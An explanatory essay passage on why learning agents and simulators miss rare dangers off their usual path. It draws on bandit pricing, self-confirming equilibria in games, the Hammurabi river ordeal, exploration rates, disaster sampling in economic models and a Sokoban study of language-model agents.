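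A simulator can also have a small average error on the path and still miss a serious danger there. Suppose it leaves out a collision that happens once in a million steps and reduces the value of the next state by 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.99, this changes the policy's value by only about 0.1. But a fleet of 1,000 robots that each take 1,000 steps a day would average one such collision a day.

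The bound in Memphis can apply to accidents if the score is 1 when an accident happens and 0 otherwise. The summed error along the agent's path then limits the error in the predicted accident rate. To support a claim that fewer than one trial in 10,000 ends in an accident, that sum would have to be below 0.0001, even if the simulator predicted no accidents. The bound would still cover only the conditions that the agent normally meets. To support the claim about the canal, the engineers would need evidence about braking at the canal's edge, or somewhere similar enough.

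## Which errors experimentation and outside data can expose

When the robot avoids a place, such as the canal's edge, the difficulty of getting evidence about it depends on where the error lies. One trial crossing can correct a false estimate for a bridge beside the depot, but a robot that must stay off the bridge can't correct the estimate at all. The table orders blind spots by what it would take to reveal them.

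| What would reveal the error | Example | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| One deviation from the policy | The bridge beside the depot pays 10, but the model predicts 4 | The robot expects to lose by trying it |
| Several deviations in a row | A shortcut lies beyond ten turnings that the robot never takes | Random choices almost never line up |
| Visits to every reachable state | One paving slab somewhere in the city is loose | There are too many places to check |
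| Data from outside the agent | The robot may not enter the bridge, or would not survive a mistake there | Somebody else must have been there in similar conditions |
| Nothing | Ice looks exactly like water to every sensor | The data are the same whether the model is right or wrong |

This order assumes that the model can represent the truth and learns from the data it gets. The seller who used a straight demand line, for example, had plenty of sales at both prices, but the model of demand stayed wrong.

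### One deviation, and why rational learners give up

If crossing the bridge once reveals the reward, even a small chance of a high reward can justify the trip, but most trials reveal much less. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who doesn't know how many customers will buy at each price. Her problem resembles a *two-armed bandit*, a slot machine with two levers whose odds the player doesn't know. He showed that even a seller who experiments in the best possible way may settle on the worse price forever.

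In a simplified version, a familiar price earns the seller 5 a day. At a new price she makes at most one sale a day, which earns 10. The new price is equally likely to be good or bad. A good price brings a sale on 60% of days and earns an average of 6 a day, while a bad one brings a sale on 40% of days and earns an average of 4. Each sale multiplies the odds that the price is good by 1.5, and each day without a sale divides them by 1.5.

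Her best plan is to charge the new price until the days without a sale outnumber the days with one by some number $N$, and then return to the familiar price. After that she learns nothing more about the new price, so she never goes back to it. If the new price is good, she still gives it up with probability $(2/3)^N$. The best $N$ depends on her discount factor.

| Discount factor | Best $N$ | Chance of giving up a good price | Chance she still gives it of being good when she stops |
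|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 44% | 31% |
| 0.99 | 6 | 9% | 8% |
| 0.999 | 11 | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The seller makes no mistake in her reasoning. With a discount factor of 0.9, she stops trying the new price even though she thinks it has a 31% chance of being better, because the benefit of finding out would come too late to make up for more days without a sale. If the new price is bad, she always gives it up eventually, so only the pessimistic error can last.

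Experiments can be worth even less when customers know that the seller is learning. A buyer may refuse a price he would otherwise accept, hoping to get a lower one later. In the model of *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, the seller often does best by charging prices that reveal nothing useful.

### What patience buys

In a second paper from 1993, Fudenberg and Levine studied what happens when everyone in a game learns and experiments rationally. They restate the result in *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003). In their model, a large population fills each role. Each person plays a fixed number of rounds, meets randomly chosen opponents, and sees only the results of her own games. Newcomers replace those who finish. They have no experience, but their initial beliefs don't rule out any way the others might behave.

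In a steady state, people who learn while facing a mixture of strategies end up playing that same mixture. Fudenberg and Levine show that as lifetimes grow without limit and the discount factor stays fixed, steady states approach self-confirming equilibria. If the discount factor then approaches 1, only Nash equilibria remain, because patient players try enough alternatives to learn what a single deviation would bring.

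The result is stronger for short games in which at most two players move in turn, nothing depends on chance, and no player is indifferent between two of her own actions. In these games, the states that survive have the same outcomes as backward induction. Patient policy makers in the inflation game would therefore try low inflation and keep it.

For a lone agent, a Nash equilibrium is an optimal policy, so very patient robots of this kind would nearly all find the best route. But in the model every agent starts over each round, so the result does not cover a robot that one wrong step can destroy.

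### The code of Hammurabi

Patience is much less effective at correcting errors two steps off the path. Under the second law in the Babylonian code of Hammurabi, a person accused of a crime jumped into the river. If he drowned, his accuser took his house. If he survived, the authorities executed the accuser, and the accused took the accuser's house. The system relied on the false belief that the river drowns guilty people more often than innocent ones.

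Fudenberg and Levine ask why Babylon needed such an elaborate procedure. If people would believe anything, the authorities could have taught them that lightning strikes every criminal, and saved the cost of witnesses and judges.

In their model, a suspect decides whether to commit a crime. If he does, a witness accuses either him or an innocent enemy. The accused must enter a river, which is equally likely to drown either of them, and the witness dies if the accused survives. Suppose, for illustration, that death is a loss of 100, the river drowns half of those who enter it, a crime is worth 20 to the suspect, and a false accusation is worth 20 to the witness. If witnesses tell the truth, the suspect's expected payoff from a crime is $20 - 50 = -30$, so he is better off obeying the law.

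The witness gets −50 on average from a true accusation and −30 from a false one, so she should lie. But if she believes that innocent people never drown, she expects −80 from a lie and tells the truth.

The belief in lightning would not last among patient people. A young suspect who isn't quite certain of it has a long life in which to use the answer, so he commits a few crimes to see what happens. Lightning doesn't strike him any more often than it strikes anyone else, and he carries on. (Since the dead can't learn, Fudenberg and Levine suggest thinking of each player as a family or gang that remembers what happened to its members.)

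A witness can test her belief about the river only after someone commits a crime. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the river treats everyone alike and a 90% chance that it never drowns the innocent. She expects a payoff of −75 from a lie, which is 25 worse than telling the truth. If she learned that the river treats everyone alike, she would gain 20 at each later crime. Suppose, generously, that one lie would settle the question, and that her discount factor is 0.99.

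- If she witnesses a crime every round, the later rounds have a combined weight of 99. Her expected later gain is $0.1 \times 20 \times 99$, or 198, so she should lie once to find out.
- If she witnesses a crime once in 1,000 rounds, her expected later gain is only about 0.2, so she should tell the truth.

Truthful witnesses keep crime rare, so witnesses have little reason to experiment. Fudenberg and Levine prove that such a state, which they call a *subgame-confirmed* equilibrium, can survive even in the limit of long lives and great patience. It is a Nash equilibrium in which play one step off the path is itself self-confirming, so beliefs about play two steps off can be false. Their proof covers games in which everybody sees all earlier moves and nobody moves twice, with some further conditions. It shows that the superstition survives for some initial beliefs, not all.

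The result also depends on why crimes occur. If crime stayed at one per 1,000 rounds for reasons unrelated to anyone's beliefs, a witness with a discount factor above about 0.99992 would find the experiment worthwhile, and the superstition would break down. In the model, however, only suspects who are still learning commit crimes, and their crimes make up a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero as lives get longer.

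The river is also essential. Without it, a witness who faced no punishment would know that she benefited from lying, so she would lie, and suspects would learn that they benefited from crime. The false belief has to concern something she can't work out from her own payoffs.

The game is only a loose model of Babylon. Fudenberg and Levine point out that a murderer who blames someone else controls both steps and can test the river as often as he likes. A lone robot has the same advantage, since it can plan a detour of several steps. But if one program chooses the route and a separately trained program controls the wheels, the second is in the witness's position, because it can learn to drive on the bridge only when the first sends the robot there.

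### Waiting for random deviations

Programmers can also make an agent deviate at random, regardless of what it expects to gain. This eventually corrects even errors two steps off the path, but it can take an extremely long time.

Suppose the robot has two options at each junction and chooses at random 10% of the time. Half of those random choices match its policy anyway, so it deviates with a probability of 5%. To find a shortcut that needs ten particular deviations in a row, it has to make all of them on the same trip, which has a probability of

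$$0.05^{10} \approx 10^{-13}$$

or about 1 in 10 trillion. At one trip per second, the average wait would be about 325,000 years. Choosing at random 20% of the time would raise the probability to 1 in 10 billion and make ordinary deliveries worse.

Bunching the random choices together helps. If the robot makes every choice at random on one trip in ten and follows its policy on the others, it makes as many random choices overall as when they are spread out, but it finds the shortcut about once in 10,000 trips, a billion times as often. With twenty turnings instead of ten, though, it would need about 10 million trips. An exploration bonus can do better, because the robot can plan the whole detour if its model includes the turnings.

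### Checking every state that can occur

If a loose slab could be anywhere in the city, even a robot that plans long detours can't rule it out without going everywhere. Visiting every state is impossible in most problems of realistic size. In the largest economy that Schaab and Scheidegger solve, with 32 countries, 65 numbers describe the state. If each number could take only ten values, there would be $10^{65}$ possible states.

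The Equilibrium World Models method therefore trains a network on selected states: those from the economy's ordinary path, small variations of them, and those that follow a disaster or another unusual start. At each state, it measures how far the network's decision violates the equations that define an equilibrium.

They tested this wider selection in a growth model where a household divides output between consumption and investment. A rare disaster cuts output by 45%, and the household can't turn its existing capital back into consumption. The economy spends about 0.5% of its time in disasters, but disasters make up 34% of the wider training set. The table gives the median errors from ten random starts.

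| Training | Normal times | Disasters, average | Disasters, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary path only | 0.00033 | 0.0053 | 0.017 |
| Wider set, exact expectations | 0.00025 | 0.00073 | 0.0017 |
| Wider set, learned expectations | 0.00039 | 0.0016 | 0.0035 |

The tenfold improvement is in the 95th percentile, while the average error in disasters fell by a factor of 7.3. Both figures come from the version that calculates the household's expectations about the future exactly. The full method replaces most of these calculations with a second network's estimates. It needed a sixth as many exact calculations while training the policy, but it reduced the average error in disasters by a smaller factor, just over three.

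More data from the ordinary path would not have produced this gain, because 41% of the states in the disaster test had less capital than 99% of the states on that path. Schaab and Scheidegger also warn against using the model's own uncertainty to decide where to sample, since that uncertainty was smallest in the rare situations where the errors were largest.

One of their theorems limits the error in a test by the errors on the training states:

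$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[R^2\big] \;\le\; 2B\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[\hat R^2\big] + L^2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\hat W - W)^2\big]\Big)$$

Here $R$ is the violation of the equations, and $\hat R$ is the violation calculated with the learned expectations $\hat W$ instead of the exact ones $W$. $L$ measures how sensitive the equations are to errors in the expectations. $B$ is the largest factor by which any state is more common in the test than in training. If the test contains only disasters, in the same proportions as in training, $B$ is about 3 for training on the wider set and 200 for training on the ordinary path. Like the coverage constant of Dann and colleagues, $B$ is not finite if the test includes a state that training leaves out.

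Another theorem connects self-confirming solutions with *rational expectations*, in which people's forecasts are correct given the model. Suppose the training set expands towards some final region while the training errors and the errors in the learned expectations shrink to zero. Under some smoothness conditions, any policy the process approaches then satisfies the equations exactly throughout that region. The theorem doesn't show that training will achieve this, or how quickly, and it applies only to the region the researchers chose to cover.

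This method doesn't work for a learned simulator, because there is no known law of motion to check its predictions against, so the robot still needs real crossings. Even in the growth model, the method checks only the solution. If real disasters cut output by 60%, a perfect solution to a model in which they cut it by 45% would still lead to the wrong advice.

### When random data made agents worse

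Wider coverage of this kind takes only computing time, whereas a learning agent needs real trials to get it. Some evidence suggests that trials chosen at random can do more harm than good. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, trained small language models to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box onto a target. Each model first played by itself and described the current and next positions. The researchers replaced its descriptions with the true ones, trained it on the corrected records, and then trained it further with rewards.

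They compared this procedure with one that used records of random moves.

| Training before the reward stage | Solved on one attempt | Solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 53.9% |
| Five passes through records of its own play | 59.8% | 69.5% |
| Five passes through records of random moves | 20.2% | 50.0% |

All three versions received the coordinates of the player, box and target. The version trained on random data therefore did much worse than the one trained on the agent's own data, and worse than the one with no such training.

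The comparison changed more than the choice of moves. In the records of random play, the sentence "I will push the box to the target" replaced the language model's own reasoning at every step. The training also taught the language model to reproduce the recorded moves, so it learned to play at random as well as to predict the results. Each figure comes from a single run with one language model on one game. A cleaner test would use random moves to train only the predictions and leave the agent's choice of moves unchanged.

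The experiment also doesn't show that the random records had wider coverage, because Chen and colleagues don't report how many positions each set of records contained. Random moves tend to stay near the start, for the same reason that the robot almost never makes ten useful deviations in a row. In Sokoban, they can also push the box into a corner, and the player can't get it out again.

Other measurements bear more directly on whether coverage is valuable for its own sake. After the full training, the Sokoban agents visited 25 different positions, of which 12 (48%) were useful, meaning they lay on a route that solved a puzzle. Agents trained only with rewards visited 40, of which 5 (12.5%) were useful. The count of useful positions favours successful agents almost by definition, since a position counts only if some attempt passing through it succeeds. Still, the results show that an agent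 can improve a great deal while visiting fewer positions.

The results are a good argument against treating a higher count of visited states as better, but they don't show that an agent's own data are enough. The language model solved only about one puzzle in six before training, so its own play still varied a lot. A robot that has settled on the corridor produces much narrower records. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the trained agents were missing better solutions.

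Schaab and Scheidegger also chose their wider training set deliberately, adding disasters because economists use such models to study them. An engineer with a limited number of real trials could likewise start with actions that might change the robot's decision if the model were wrong about them. The bridge is such an action if its reward could plausibly exceed the corridor's, but a dead end whose reward could never exceed 5 is not.

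### What other people's trials add

When a rule or the risk of destruction keeps the agent from trying an action, the agent depends on records from others who have tried it under similar conditions. The source of the labels also matters. When Chen and colleagues trained their language model on its own descriptions of the positions, its success rate after the reward stage was 39.2%, compared with 59.8% when they used the true descriptions.

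Sharing results also makes unlikely possibilities worth testing. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the bridge yields 10, and otherwise it yields 4. On average, a robot's first crossing yields about 2 less than taking the corridor. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected later gain for one robot is $0.001 \times 4 \times 9$, or 0.036, so the trial isn't worthwhile. If an operator with 1,000 robots sends one across and tells the rest the result, the expected later gain is 36.

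If the robots have 1,000 different owners, each owner gains only 0.036 from her own test and would rather wait for somebody else's. Sharing records doesn't solve this unless someone agrees to pay for a test. Some theories of learning in games avoid the problem by assuming that everybody sees the result whenever one person deviates. Under that assumption, a whole city could learn something about the river from one false accusation.

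### Errors that no data will show

No experiment can distinguish between two models that predict the same observations under every policy the agent could follow. If the observations include the reward, the two models also give each of these policies the same value, so the agent loses nothing by believing the wrong one, as long as its sensors and the places it can reach stay the same and its recorded reward includes everything that matters.

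In the simplest case, a room has no door, so no trip will contradict whatever the robot's model predicts about the inside. If builders add a door, the error becomes an ordinary one that a single deviation may reveal.

Sensors create a similar limit. The robot whose model merged dry and icy mornings had a camera that could detect the difference. But if the bridge is always either wet or icy, and ice looks exactly like water to every sensor, the robot can't distinguish the two however often it crosses. With a thermometer, it could cross only on wet days. The robot could find little evidence in its records that it was missing this distinction, because the results would look the same if crossings went well or badly at random.

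The recorded reward may also leave out a harm. Each crossing might wear down a cable that no sensor monitors, so the robot's records show no problem until the cable snaps. An experiment could expose this danger, but only by causing the accident. If nobody has ever recorded such an accident, engineers can estimate the risk only from safe trips. After a million independent trips without an accident, they can say with 95% confidence that the risk is below about 3 in a million per trip. That limit applies only to trips like the recorded ones, not to a heavier robot or a different route.

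Engineers can sometimes calculate the result of a test that would do too much damage to run. If a cable can hold at most 50 kg, they don't need to hang a 60 kg robot from it to know that the cable will break. But somebody had to break a similar cable to find that limit.
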